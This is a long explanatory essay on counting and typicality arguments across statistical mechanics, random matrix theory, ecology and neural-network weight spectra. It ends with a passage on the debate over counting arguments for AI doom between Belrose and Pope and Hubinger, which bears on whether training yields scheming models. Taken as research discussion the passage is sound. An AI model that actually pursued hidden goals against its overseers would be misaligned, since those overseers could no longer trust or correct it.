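By the odds formula, a large enough imbalance in measure outweighs even a large error in the probabilities. Consider two classes of microstates, one with every particle on the left and the other containing the rest. For 100 particles, the second class has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ times the measure of the first. Even if each microstate in the first class were 10²⁴ times as likely as the average microstate in the second, the odds would still be over a million to one against finding every particle on the left.

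For 10²³ particles, the odds against all of them being in the left half are about 10^(3.01 × 10²²) to 1. Even a selection ratio of 10^(10²⁰) in favour of the left half would only lower the exponent from 3.01 × 10²² to 3.00 × 10²². So we don't need to know the selection ratio, only that it is far smaller than the measure ratio.

But a bias too small to notice in one molecule can make a count badly wrong when it applies to all of them. Consider air in a tube two metres tall. Gravity makes each molecule slightly more likely to be in the lower half, which ends up with about 0.01% more air than the upper half. If we counted positions and ignored gravity, the odds against this small difference would be more than 10^(10¹³) to 1. The count fails because the bias applies to each of about 10²³ molecules. Physicists get the right answer by including gravity in the energy, so that the constraint on total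 energy accounts for the bias.

A "moderate" factor is therefore one that doesn't grow exponentially with the number of particles, whereas the imbalance does. Goldstein, in *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, argues that a measure of what is typical serves only to identify sets of exceptions small enough to ignore. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a region has a measure of 1/2 or 3/4, and many measures would work equally well, provided that the same sets are tiny under all of them.

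Frigg (2010), in *Why Typicality Does Not Explain the Approach to Equilibrium*, doubts that we can take this agreement for granted. The motion of a particular system may also preserve other measures, and one of them could give a large size to a set that the usual measure makes small. Defenders reply that only the usual measure is preserved by every possible set of forces. Frigg answers that a given system has only one set of forces, so it's unclear why the others should matter.

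### Ergodicity

Physicists traditionally try to show that the motion isn't trapped by showing that it's ergodic. For almost all starting points, the share of time an ergodic system spends in a region, over an infinite time, equals that region's share of the energy surface (the set of microstates with the system's energy). If equilibrium fills 99.9% of the surface, the system is in equilibrium 99.9% of the time. The mathematician George Birkhoff proved that a system is ergodic exactly when its energy surface can't be divided into two parts of positive size that the motion never crosses between.

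Ergodicity would justify the count, but it is too strong a requirement, because statistical mechanics works well for some systems that aren't ergodic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) gives two examples: an ideal gas, whose particles don't interact, and a solid whose molecules only vibrate around fixed positions.

Ergodic motion is also far too slow to explain how real gases reach equilibrium. Goldstein estimates that a gas of 10²⁰ particles would need a time of order 10^(10²⁰) to explore its whole energy surface, and adds that the unit of time hardly matters. Real gases reach equilibrium in far less time. They don't have to visit every region, because a pressure measurement would give practically the same result in nearly all of them. The counting argument only requires that the motion carry the gas out of the rare microstates and into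 the common ones.

### Does the count explain why gases spread?

Joel Lebowitz and Sheldon Goldstein think that the sizes of the macrostates mostly explain why a gas reaches equilibrium. Goldstein argues that the equilibrium macrostate is so large that a gas could stay out of it for long only if the motion or the starting microstate were "ridiculously special".

Frigg objects that a system doesn't move towards a region just because the region is large. He uses an example from the philosopher Jos Uffink, the path that a system traces through phase space. The path is a line with no volume, so almost every microstate lies off it. Yet the system never leaves the path, because the path consists of the states the system passes through.

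The example is artificial, because nobody would use such a path as a macrostate. But Liouville's theorem leads to a similar worry about a real gas. The equilibrium microstates that will put every particle on the left one minute from now can't take up more volume than the left-half microstates they will become, so they are at most about 1 in 2^*N* of all equilibrium microstates. That's a good reason not to expect the air in a room to rush to one side. But the theorem doesn't limit how many left-half microstates stay on the left. All of them could, as they do when the wall is in place. The sizes of the macrostates therefore explain why a gas stays spread out much better than they explain why it spreads out in the first place.

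Lebowitz and Goldstein also argue that almost all the microstates within any macrostate lead to higher entropy. Frigg replies that this doesn't follow from the sizes of the macrostates, and that it holds in some toy models but not others. The claim holds for the Kac ring, in which black and white balls move around a circle and change colour at marked points. According to calculations that Lavis described to Frigg, it fails for the baker's gas, whose particles move like points in dough that is repeatedly stretched and folded.

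In *Demystifying typicality*, Frigg and Werndl (2012) try to explain why typical starting states of a gas reach equilibrium. They argue that typical laws of motion for a gas are ergodic except on a small part of the energy surface. But this argument also relies on typicality, now of laws instead of microstates, and any particular gas obeys only one law, which may not be typical.

Mathematicians have made progress on dilute gases by studying the motion itself. In 1872, Boltzmann derived an equation for how collisions change the distribution of particles' velocities, and showed that under this equation the distribution approaches the Maxwell distribution. But he had to assume that two particles' velocities are unrelated before they collide. In 1975, Oscar Lanford proved that a very dilute gas of hard spheres approximately follows the equation from most starting states. His proof covered only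 about two-fifths of the average time between a particle's collisions, which is less than a billionth of a second for the air in a room.

Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma have since extended the result for hard spheres to arbitrarily long times, as long as the equation still has a well-behaved solution. *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials* (Deng, Jiang and Wu, 2026) does the same for particles that repel each other at short range. An OpenAI preprint from October 2026 also covers some attractive forces. These results support Goldstein's expectation about gases. But the proofs require tracking long histories of collisions and showing that the troublesome ones are rare, and Frigg said that this kind of work couldn't be done using the sizes alone.

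### Knowledge and entanglement

Jaynes instead saw statistical mechanics as inference from limited information. His rule is to choose the probabilities with the greatest entropy, a measure of how spread out they are, that are consistent with what we know, because they assume the least beyond it. If we know only which results are possible, the rule makes them equally likely. If we also know that a die's rolls average 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5, the probabilities rise from about 5% for a one to about 35% for a six.

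For a gas with a known average energy, the rule gives the standard formulas of statistical mechanics. The usual objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most fundamental, is that kettles boil because of what their molecules do, regardless of what anyone knows about them. The rule also ignores how the molecules move. If a gas has a conserved quantity that we don't know about, we'll assign probability to microstates the gas can't reach. A failed prediction might later reveal the missing constraint.

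Quantum mechanics offers another way to avoid simply assuming equal probabilities. A large isolated system can be in a single pure state, the most complete description quantum mechanics allows, while its parts are entangled, so that no part has a pure state of its own. *The foundations of statistical mechanics from entanglement* (Popescu, Short and Winter, 2006) proved that for almost every pure state of the whole, a small part looks almost exactly as it would if all the allowed states of the whole were equally likely. Physicists call this canonical typicality.

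The agreement can be very close. Suppose the whole is 100 atoms with two possible levels each, and we measure only ten of them. The largest difference in the probability of any measurement result, averaged over all pure states of the whole, is less than one in a trillion.

In *Quantum Thermodynamics and Canonical Typicality* (2017), Facchi and Garnero propose replacing the assumption of equal probabilities with this result. The result removes the need to average over many imaginary copies of the system, since a single state of the whole is enough. But "almost every" still depends on a measure over pure states, and Popescu and his colleagues use a uniform one. States with no entanglement are among the rare exceptions, and an experimenter can prepare one deliberately. We'd again have to study the motion to show that such a state will become entangled.

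### When the motion stays trapped

A row of identical balls on a frictionless track is a simple case in which the count fails. When two balls collide head-on without losing energy, they swap velocities, so no new speeds ever appear. If the balls start with speeds spread evenly between one and two metres per second, their speeds will always stay in that range. Counting the microstates with the same total energy instead predicts a Maxwell distribution, with about two-thirds of the balls outside the range. The balls do spread out along the track, though, so the count can predict their density correctly even though it gets their speeds wrong.

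The row of balls is an integrable system, meaning it has as many independent conserved quantities as moving parts. For 32 particles on a line, the energy surface has 63 dimensions, but the conserved quantities confine the motion to a surface with at most 32. Physicists once regarded such systems as rare exceptions. In 1923, Enrico Fermi argued that almost any small disturbance would make them ergodic.

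In the early 1950s, Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou studied this process with one of the first computer simulations in physics. They modelled a chain of 16, 32 or 64 particles joined by springs. With ideal springs, the chain's motion is a sum of independent wave patterns, called modes, and each mode keeps its energy forever. The team made the springs slightly nonlinear so that the modes could exchange energy, and started the chain with all its energy in the first mode.

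The microcanonical ensemble predicts that each mode will end up with an equal share of the energy on average, or about 3% in a chain of 32. Baldovin and colleagues think Fermi very likely had no doubt about this and only wanted to know how long it would take. Instead, the first mode shared its energy with a few others, and then almost all of it returned to the first mode. *Wave Turbulence and thermalization in one-dimensional chains* (2023) reports that Fermi was enthusiastic about the result and considered it a "little" discovery.

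Andrey Kolmogorov had already outlined a theorem that helps to explain it, which Vladimir Arnold and Jürgen Moser later completed. If the disturbance to an integrable system is small enough, most of the surfaces that confine its motion survive, slightly distorted. The original theorem doesn't apply directly to the chain, but Bob Rink later proved that almost all the chain's motions at sufficiently low energy are quasiperiodic, meaning they nearly repeat themselves forever.

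*The Fermi-Pasta-Ulam-Tsingou problem after 70 years* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that many very large chains do share out their energy, in a time proportional to 1/*g*², where *g* measures how far the chain is from an integrable one. Halving *g* therefore quadruples the time. In systems where each mode involves only a small part of the chain, simulations also show ranges of *g* where the time grows as 1/*g*⁴ or 1/*g*⁶, so halving *g* can make it 16 or 64 times as long. Nobody knows whether sharing stops completely in these systems below some value of *g*.

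The equal-shares prediction is the same for all these chains, but whether it is correct depends on the chain's length, the strength of the disturbance and how long we wait, none of which are included in the count.

Glass is a more familiar example of a trapped system. If a liquid cools slowly, its molecules may have time to settle into a crystal, but if it cools quickly, they can get stuck in a disordered arrangement that could take far longer to change than anyone will wait. Counting all the arrangements would predict the crystal. Counting only those near the current arrangement can describe the glass quite well, but we need to know the glass's history to identify them. Two pieces of glass with the same composition, temperature and pressure can have different densities because one cooled faster.

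### The same count applied to the past

The count also fails when we use it to infer the past. Suppose a gas is halfway through spreading across a box. Most of the microstates that fit its present density lead to a more even spread, so we correctly predict that it will keep spreading. But the laws of motion are reversible, meaning that the gas would retrace its path if we reversed every particle's velocity. Most of those microstates therefore also came from a more even spread, so the same count wrongly implies that the gas was more evenly spread a moment ago.

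Frigg gives the general argument. If only 1 in 1,000 of the gas's possible microstates leads to lower entropy, then only 1 in 1,000 came from lower entropy, because reversing the velocities turns each microstate of the first kind into one of the second without changing their volume. At least 998 in 1,000 must therefore have higher entropy both before and after the present moment.

We avoid this mistake for a gas in a laboratory because we know that someone put the gas behind a wall. But that person, the wall and the pump also had a low-entropy past. Goldstein traces Earth's supply of low entropy to the Sun, and ultimately to the early universe. Most physicists and philosophers who take Boltzmann's approach therefore add the Past Hypothesis, the assumption that the universe began in a state of very low entropy.

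The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose estimated that such states occupy about one part in 10^(10¹²³) of the phase space of possible universes. If he is right, our universe began in one of these states even though nearly all of the phase space lies outside them. However large the imbalance, a count is unreliable unless we have reason to think that the process samples the space at least roughly evenly.

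The physicist Richard Feynman called it ridiculous to suppose that the early universe was a chance fluctuation out of equilibrium, even though such a fluctuation would eventually happen if the universe were ergodic and lasted long enough. Small fluctuations are vastly more common than large ones, so if we lived in one, we should expect it to be just big enough to produce what we have already seen. Yet whenever astronomers look at a new part of the sky, they find more stars in a similar condition, and palaeontologists keep digging up bones like those they found before.

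Goldstein hopes that gravity will make the Past Hypothesis less strange. An ordinary gas has high entropy when it's evenly spread, but matter that gravity pulls together has higher entropy when it clumps, so an evenly spread early universe would have been a simple, natural starting point with very low entropy. The philosopher John Earman calls the hypothesis "not even false", because the entropy of the whole universe has no clear definition in general relativity. Huw Price thinks that the low starting entropy needs an explanation, while Craig Callender replies that starting conditions aren't the kind of thing that needs one.

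## Random matrices and results that barely depend on the measure

Counting works for a gas partly because the motion preserves one particular measure. Some results in random-matrix theory hold under a very wide range of measures, as does the fairness of a roulette wheel.

A matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. For certain lists, it just multiplies every number by the same factor, called an eigenvalue of the matrix. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 3 and 1. A random matrix has entries drawn from a probability distribution, which serves as the measure.

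### Energy levels of heavy nuclei

In quantum mechanics, a system's possible energies are the eigenvalues of its Hamiltonian, a matrix that depends on the forces between the system's parts. In the 1950s, nobody could calculate the energy levels of a uranium nucleus, which has more than 230 interacting protons and neutrons. The physicist Eugene Wigner replaced the unknown Hamiltonian with a symmetric matrix of random numbers and asked how far apart its eigenvalues would be. According to *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*, this approach reproduced many aspects of the experimental data because those properties of uranium were typical of any sufficiently complex system.

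Suppose the entries on and above the diagonal of an *N* × *N* symmetric matrix are independent, with mean zero and variance 1/*N*. As *N* grows, the density of the eigenvalues approaches Wigner's semicircle law:

> *ρ*(*x*) = √(4 − *x*²) ÷ 2π, for *x* between −2 and 2

About 61% of the eigenvalues of a large matrix therefore lie between −1 and 1. This is wrong as a prediction about nuclei, because their energy levels get closer together as the energy rises and so don't follow a semicircle.

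Wigner's formula for the gaps does much better. Let *s* be the gap between two neighbouring levels, divided by the average gap in that part of the spectrum. Its probability density is approximately

> *p*(*s*) = (π*s*/2) exp(−π*s*²/4)

If the levels had nothing to do with one another, like raindrops landing along a wire, the density would be exp(−*s*). The two formulas give very different numbers of small and large gaps:

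| Gap, relative to the average | Random matrix | Unrelated levels |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.01 | 0.008% | 1.0% |
| Less than 0.1 | 0.8% | 9.5% |
| More than 2 | 4.3% | 13.5% |
| More than 3 | 0.09% | 5.0% |

A two-by-two matrix shows why small gaps are so rare. If its rows are (*a*, *b*) and (*b*, *c*), the gap between its eigenvalues is √((*a* − *c*)² + 4*b*²). The gap is tiny only if *a* − *c* and *b* are both tiny, so the chance of a gap below a small threshold falls by a factor of about 100 when the threshold is made ten times smaller.

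Wigner's formula comes from this two-row case. Michel Gaudin later found the exact answer for large matrices with entries drawn from a bell curve, which differs from Wigner's by only a few per cent (Erdős and Yau, 2011, *Universality of local spectral statistics of random matrices*).

### Universality

Nobody thinks the entries of uranium's Hamiltonian really come from a bell curve, so Wigner's approach makes sense only if the gaps have the same statistics for other distributions too. Mathematicians call this property universality, and it was a conjecture for about 40 years.

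László Erdős, Benjamin Schlein, Horng-Tzer Yau and their co-workers proved that, for a very general class of matrices, local statistics such as the gaps in the middle of the spectrum approach those of a bell-curve matrix as *N* grows. The entries have to be independent, apart from the symmetry of the matrix, with mean zero and the same variance. Very large entries also have to be rare enough that the average of the entries' absolute values, raised to a power slightly above four, stays bounded.

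Tao and Vu (2009), in *Random matrices*, used a different method, which also requires independent entries and assumes that the chance of a large entry falls off exponentially. They start with one random matrix and replace its entries, one at a time, with entries from another distribution. If the two distributions have the same first four moments (the averages of the entry and of its square, cube and fourth power), each replacement changes the local statistics by only about 1/*N*^2.5. For entries on the diagonal, matching the first two moments is enough. There are about *N*²/2 replacements, so the total change is at most about 1/√*N*, which approaches zero as the matrix grows.

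The proof by Erdős, Yau and their co-workers shows more of the mechanism. They add a little bell-curve noise to every entry and watch the eigenvalues move. The eigenvalues repel one another like charged particles, so the gaps between neighbours settle into the universal pattern in a time of about 1/*N*, long before the overall density has changed much. They then show that so little noise can't have altered the gap statistics, so those statistics must already have been universal.

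It's easy to miss how strong this result is. Suppose one person fills a symmetric matrix with coin flips, writing +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and another fills one with numbers from a bell curve. The first person's measure gives all its probability to matrices that have zero probability under the second's. They disagree about as much as two people can, yet they predict the same gaps. Poincaré's explanation of the roulette wheel at least needed a smooth spread of speeds, and coin flips aren't smooth at all. (They were also the hardest case to prove. Coin flips have a different fourth moment from a bell curve with the same variance, so Tao and Vu's main theorem doesn't cover them directly.)

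The same pattern seems to occur even where nothing is random. Mathematicians conjecture that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are closely connected to the prime numbers, have random-matrix statistics, and Hugh Montgomery proved a special case of this.

However, universality gives the proportion of small gaps but not the energy of any particular level, just as counting microstates gives the pressure of a gas but not the position of a molecule. The proportion also depends on the kind of symmetry. In a strong magnetic field, *b* in the two-row example becomes a complex number, with a real and an imaginary part. A small gap then requires three quantities to be small rather than two, so small gaps are even rarer.

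### When the assumptions fail

If the distribution of the entries has very heavy tails, a few very large entries can dominate the matrix. In a symmetric matrix with 100 rows and most entries around 1, a single off-diagonal entry of 1,000 and its mirror image produce one eigenvalue near 1,000 and another near −1,000. When such entries are common enough, the distribution of the eigenvalues also has a heavy tail, and the semicircle law fails.

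Sparse matrices, which consist mostly of zeros, cause a different problem. A random network with *N* nodes can be written as a matrix with a 1 wherever two nodes are linked and a 0 everywhere else. The universality proof that Erdős and Yau describe applies when the average number of links per node is much larger than *N*^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a network of a million nodes. If nodes have only three links on average, about 5% of them have none. Each of those nodes contributes an eigenvalue of exactly zero, so thousands of the gaps between eigenvalues are zero, where the formula predicts almost none.

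Erdős and Yau also describe universality results for families of matrices whose entries depend on one another in a particular, very symmetrical way, so independence isn't always necessary. But we can't ignore dependence in general.

Integrable quantum systems are the usual exception, like the row of balls that never reached a Maxwell distribution. The energy of a particle in a rectangular box, for example, is the sum of one number for its side-to-side motion and another for its up-and-down motion. Two different combinations can give almost the same sum, and nothing pushes these levels apart, so the gaps typically follow exp(−*s*). Putting a round obstacle in the box makes the motion chaotic, and the gaps then follow the random-matrix pattern. Physicists expect the same of chaotic systems in general, but Erdős and Yau wrote that nobody had proved it for any truly interacting quantum system.

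The ensemble can be wrong in almost every detail and still predict the gaps, provided that the system isn't integrable, a condition we can't check from the ensemble.

### May's random ecosystems

In 1972, Robert May's *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* applied Wigner's idea to ecology. Most ecologists then thought that complex ecosystems were more stable than simple ones. May asked what would happen if species affected one another at random.

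Suppose an ecosystem of *S* species is at equilibrium. The entry in row *i* and column *j* of its community matrix is the effect of a small change in species *j* on the growth of species *i*. Each pair of species interacts with probability *C*, called the connectance, and the interaction strengths have mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. The diagonal entries are all −*d*, where *d* measures self-regulation, or how strongly a species tends to return to its usual numbers on its own.

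The equilibrium is stable only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, since otherwise some small disturbance will grow. This matrix isn't symmetric, so its eigenvalues can be complex numbers, and they fill a disc instead of a line. For large *S*, the disc has its centre at −*d* and a radius of *σ*√(*SC*). It stays to the left of zero only if

> *σ*√(*SC*) < *d*

With *σ* = 0.5, *C* = 0.1 and *d* = 1, the limit is 40 species. Well above the limit, nearly every random community matrix is unstable. As with the semicircle, changing the distribution of the interaction strengths makes almost no difference if the variance stays the same.

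Yet tropical forests and coral reefs persist with far more species than that. *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* analysed 116 food webs from around the world and found that stability wasn't associated with the number of species, connectance or interaction strength.

May's mathematics was correct, but real interactions aren't independent. A fox that eats rabbits, for example, benefits at their expense. Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, kept May's distribution for the individual entries and changed only how they pair up. In a predator-prey matrix, the two entries for each interacting pair have opposite signs. This narrows the disc to a tall ellipse, so *σ*√(*SC*) can be as large as 2.75*d*. In a mixture of competition and mutualism, where the two entries have the same sign, the ellipse is wide and the limit is 0.61*d*. With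 the same *σ*, *C* and *d* as before, the limit is about 300 species for predators and prey and about 15 for the mixture.

These three ensembles have the same average entry, the same variance and the same number of positive and negative entries. Because of universality, an ecologist can be wrong about the shape of the distribution without changing the result, but leaving out a correlation between entries can change it. In the *Nature* version, Allesina and Tang (2012) add that a predator-prey network can be arbitrarily large and still be stable if the pairs are tightly coupled. If every predator's gain exactly matched its prey's loss, the ellipse of eigenvalues would have no width.

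Adding realism doesn't always help, however. When Allesina and Tang arranged predators and prey as in two standard models of food webs, the networks became less stable. In one set of simulations, the largest network with an even chance of stability had 148 species without this structure, and 125 or 75 with it, depending on the model. They also found that many weak interactions make predator-prey networks less stable, whereas the study of 116 food webs found that weak interactions, combined with the correlation between predators and prey, help to stabilise real ones. So it's hard to tell in advance which omissions from a model matter.

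Another reply to May is that species arrive, compete and die out, so the ecosystems we see are made up of survivors and their matrices are not drawn at random. *Gardner volumes and self-organization in a minimal model of complex ecosystems* (2026) describes large communities as survivors from a much larger pool of species, with a matrix that the dynamics have "pruned". In the odds formula, unstable communities have an overwhelming advantage in measure, but the selection ratio can favour stable communities even more strongly, since an unstable one may keep losing species until the rest can coexist.

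Baron, Jewell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Gaussian random matrices determine the stability of Lotka-Volterra communities*, worked out what this pruning does to the eigenvalues. They started with a large pool of species that interact at random, let some go extinct under a standard model of population growth, and studied the matrix of the survivors' interactions. Nearly all its eigenvalues still fill the ellipse that random-matrix theory predicts, but one lies outside it, and assuming a bell-curve matrix with the same mean, variance and correlations gives the wrong value for that one. In this model, the community's stability depends on this outlier, which determines when the survivors' numbers grow without limit.

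Some later work is more favourable to May's result. *The feasibility and stability of large complex biological networks* (Stone, 2018) showed that if a random interaction matrix is stable and every species has a positive population, the community is stable too, even when growth depends on density in a way that May's disc doesn't describe. But *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems* (Mazzarisi and Smerlak, 2024) found that complexity can even stabilise communities of competitors, if the effects of other species grow faster with density than self-regulation does.

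I think May's argument achieved what he wanted. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) calls it "something of a polemic" against the idea that complexity makes ecosystems stable, and a random ensemble is a valid counterexample to that idea. It would be a mistake, though, to use the count to predict whether real ecosystems are stable. May concluded that ecologists should look for the "devious strategies of nature" that let large systems endure.

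### Weight matrices before and after training

The weights between two layers of a neural network also form a matrix. It usually isn't square, so researchers study its singular values, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. (Their squares are the eigenvalues of a related symmetric matrix.)

Before training, developers usually fill each weight matrix with independent random numbers. If it has *m* rows and *n* columns, with *m* no larger than *n*, and its entries have standard deviation *σ*, nearly all the singular values lie between

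> *σ*√*n* (1 − √(*m*/*n*)) and *σ*√*n* (1 + √(*m*/*n*))

For a matrix with 1,024 rows, 4,096 columns and *σ* = 1/64, the singular values lie between 0.5 and 1.5. The Marchenko-Pastur law gives their exact density between these limits. It works very well for untrained networks because developers draw the initial weights in a way that satisfies its assumptions.

Training changes the spectrum of a network's weights. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, Martin and Mahoney (2018) studied many image-recognition networks and found that the spectra of small or old ones mostly followed the Marchenko-Pastur law, apart from a few large outliers. In nearly all the large modern networks, the spectrum had a heavy tail, with no clear boundary between a random bulk and the outliers. Reducing the batch size, the number of examples in each training step, from 500 to 2 moved a small network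 from the random-looking pattern to the heavy-tailed one, and its accuracy on new images rose along the way.

*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) notes that the individual weights of trained networks aren't heavy-tailed, so they can't explain a heavy-tailed spectrum. The independence assumption therefore fails, as it did for foxes and rabbits. If we shuffled the entries of such a matrix, the Marchenko-Pastur law would describe its spectrum again, because shuffling keeps the values but destroys the relationships between the weights, where training stored its information.

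Researchers have some idea where in the spectrum this information is. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, studied three language models, BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B. They compared the directions that each weight matrix stretches with the main directions in which its inputs vary when the model reads real text. In one BERT matrix, the directions for singular values outside the Marchenko-Pastur range overlapped with the main input directions by more than 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. The best match among 768 unrelated directions would usually be about 0.12. Inside the range, the overlap was much lower. Some of the informative singular values were unusually small rather than large, and removing small ones after fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) badly hurt performance.

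Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, found that Wigner's formula fits the gaps between singular values even after training, in networks ranging from small image classifiers to the much larger AlexNet and VGG19. They take this as evidence that most of each matrix is still random, with the learned information in a few large singular values.

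That may be right for these networks, but the gaps are weak evidence for it. Universality means that the gaps come out the same for a huge variety of matrices, so a matrix can change a great deal without changing them. Thamm and colleagues themselves point out that a network trained to imitate one with random weights can succeed perfectly and still match every random-matrix prediction. When a prediction holds under many measures, confirming it doesn't show which of them is correct.

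Martin and Mahoney's followers use the shape of the spectrum to judge how good a network is. They summarise the tail with an exponent, *α*, and regard values between 2 and 6 as a sign of good training. Thamm and colleagues found that the tails of most networks they tested don't follow a power law, so a single exponent may not describe them properly. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) instead derives a score from the singular values of a network's last layer. The score correlated strongly with performance in many vision and language models, and the paper's theory implies that there is an optimal level of tail heaviness.

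Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, tested *α* more directly. They trained 100 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and on average every layer had an *α* between 2 and 6. Then they reset one layer at a time, either to its values before training or to new random values. Many networks were still accurate after a reset even though the layer's *α* was far outside the good range. Others lost most of their accuracy while *α* stayed near 5.

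These results are compatible because spectra may correlate with quality among networks trained in the usual ways, even though someone can deliberately construct exceptions. But the exceptions show that a heavy tail isn't what makes a network perform well.

A more basic limitation is that the spectrum doesn't determine a system's values. Multiplying all the parameters in a network's last layer by −1 leaves every singular value unchanged, but the network then gives its highest score to whichever answer it used to score lowest.

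## Counting functions and counting parameters

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope parody the counting argument about AI goals by applying a similar count to generalisation, which means giving the right answers on inputs the network hasn't seen. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function (a complete table of inputs and outputs), while one that memorises only has to get the training examples right and can do almost anything on other inputs. Far more functions memorise than generalise, so by this count training should nearly always produce a network that overfits, which means that it does well on its training data and badly on everything else.

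### Four-digit addition

Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 10⁸ possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. A function assigns one of those sums to each problem, so there are 19,999^(10⁸) possible functions, a number with about 430 million digits.

Requiring the right answer to all 992 training problems removes only about 4,300 of those 430 million digits. About 1 in 10^185,000,000 of the remaining functions get more than half of the other problems right. Belrose and Pope's software couldn't compute this proportion, but it can be calculated with logarithms. The trained network generalised even though so few of the functions that fit the training set do.

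Networks can represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks with a loss that also rewarded poor performance on a separate set of data. These "poisoned" networks got nearly all their training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. Some were quite close in parameter space to an ordinary trained network that got 98.5% of new examples right.

The count also implies that wider networks, which can represent more functions, should generalise worse. Belrose and Pope report that they usually generalise better.

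In the addition example, training overcame a ratio of 10^185,000,000 to 1, which looks too large for any realistic selection ratio to cancel. Unlike a moderate bias in a gas, training's bias toward some functions over others can evidently grow as fast as the imbalance, so an enormous ratio isn't enough to make an argument from counting functions reliable.

### Spare bits

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the parody's count is wrong. His example was fitting a rule to points on a straight line. The parody counts the line as one possibility and each way of memorising the points as another. But many programs compute the same line. We can take the shortest one and add comments, or other bits that do nothing, and each result is another program for the line.

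Suppose a computer reads a file of 1,000 bits, and the shortest program for the line takes up the first 50 bits. The other 950 bits make no difference, so 2⁹⁵⁰ files compute the line. A memorising program might need 80 bits of instructions and another 320 to store 20 answers of 16 bits each, leaving 600 bits that can determine its answers for all other inputs.

Although there are up to 2⁶⁰⁰ memorising functions and only one line, 2⁹⁵⁰ files compute the line and only 2⁶⁰⁰ memorise, a difference of a factor of 2³⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁵. The variety of memorisers doesn't make up the difference, because specifying one uses the same bits that the line program leaves spare.

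Hubinger's calculation uses the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. If random bits are fed to a computer that can run any program, a particular program of *L* bits comes up with probability 2^(−*L*). A function whose shortest program has *K* bits therefore gets a probability of roughly 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. The prior still applies the principle of indifference, but to the bits of a program rather than to functions.

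Belrose and Pope answer appeals to simplicity with a second parody. An overfitting network could do something very simple outside its training set, such as giving the same answer to every problem, while a generalising network has to do something complicated there. So simplicity should favour overfitting too. This parody is weaker than the first because it ignores the bits needed to store the training answers. Storing 992 sums at about 14.3 bits each takes around 14,000 bits, whereas a program that adds whole numbers might take a few hundred.

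One of the essay's authors replied more convincingly that training a network searches over the parameters of a circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time, not over programs of different lengths, so the universal prior doesn't apply. Hubinger answered that it's easy to restrict the calculation to algorithms of a fixed size, and that he usually does. He agreed that counting functions doesn't work, and said the counting arguments he likes had always been about parameters.

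The 1,000-bit files show that Hubinger's answer can work, since they are all the same length and the line still wins. They don't show whether a network's parameters have spare room in the same way, which we can only find out by looking at networks.

### The parameter-function map

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network computes with that setting. Many settings give the same function, so if we choose the parameters at random, some functions can be much more likely than others.

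The simplest example is a perceptron, a network with a single unit. Suppose it has two inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. Suppose also that both weights come independently from the same bell curve, centred on zero. The perceptron can compute six functions:

| When it outputs 1 | Weights that produce this | Number of inputs that give 1 | Probability |
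|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Both negative | 0 | 1/4 |
| First on and second off | First positive, second negative and larger in size | 1 | 1/8 |
| Second on and first off | Second positive, first negative and larger in size | 1 | 1/8 |
| First on | First positive, second negative and smaller in size | 2 | 1/8 |
| Second on | Second positive, first negative and smaller in size | 2 | 1/8 |
| At least one on | Both positive | 3 | 1/4 |

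Counting functions would give each of the perceptron's six possible functions a probability of 1/6. With random weights, the perceptron is instead equally likely to output 1 for zero, one, two or three of the four possible inputs.

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that this holds for any number *n* of input bits. The number of possible inputs for which a perceptron of this kind outputs 1 is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 2^*n* − 1. The proof requires only that flipping the sign of a weight doesn't change its probability, so it covers many distributions besides the bell curve.

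With seven inputs, the function that never outputs 1 has a probability of 1/128. Seven functions output 1 for exactly one input, and their combined probability is 1/128. Far more functions output 1 for about half the inputs, and their combined probability is also 1/128. The more functions there are in a class, the less probable each one is on average.

A perceptron can't compute most functions, but Mingard and colleagues also proved that adding layers of ReLUs strengthens the bias towards lopsided functions, at least in the limit of very wide networks. ReLUs are units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Simple functions aren't always lopsided, though. A function whose outputs alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 is very simple but balanced. In a perceptron with seven inputs, functions like this one were more likely than other balanced functions, so the perceptron was also biased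 towards simplicity among balanced functions.

### Why a probable function must be simple

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, apply a general result about maps from random inputs to outputs. For a function *f*, it says that

> *P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*)

where *P*(*f*) is the probability of *f* under random parameters and *K*(*f*) is an estimate of its description length. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on the function.

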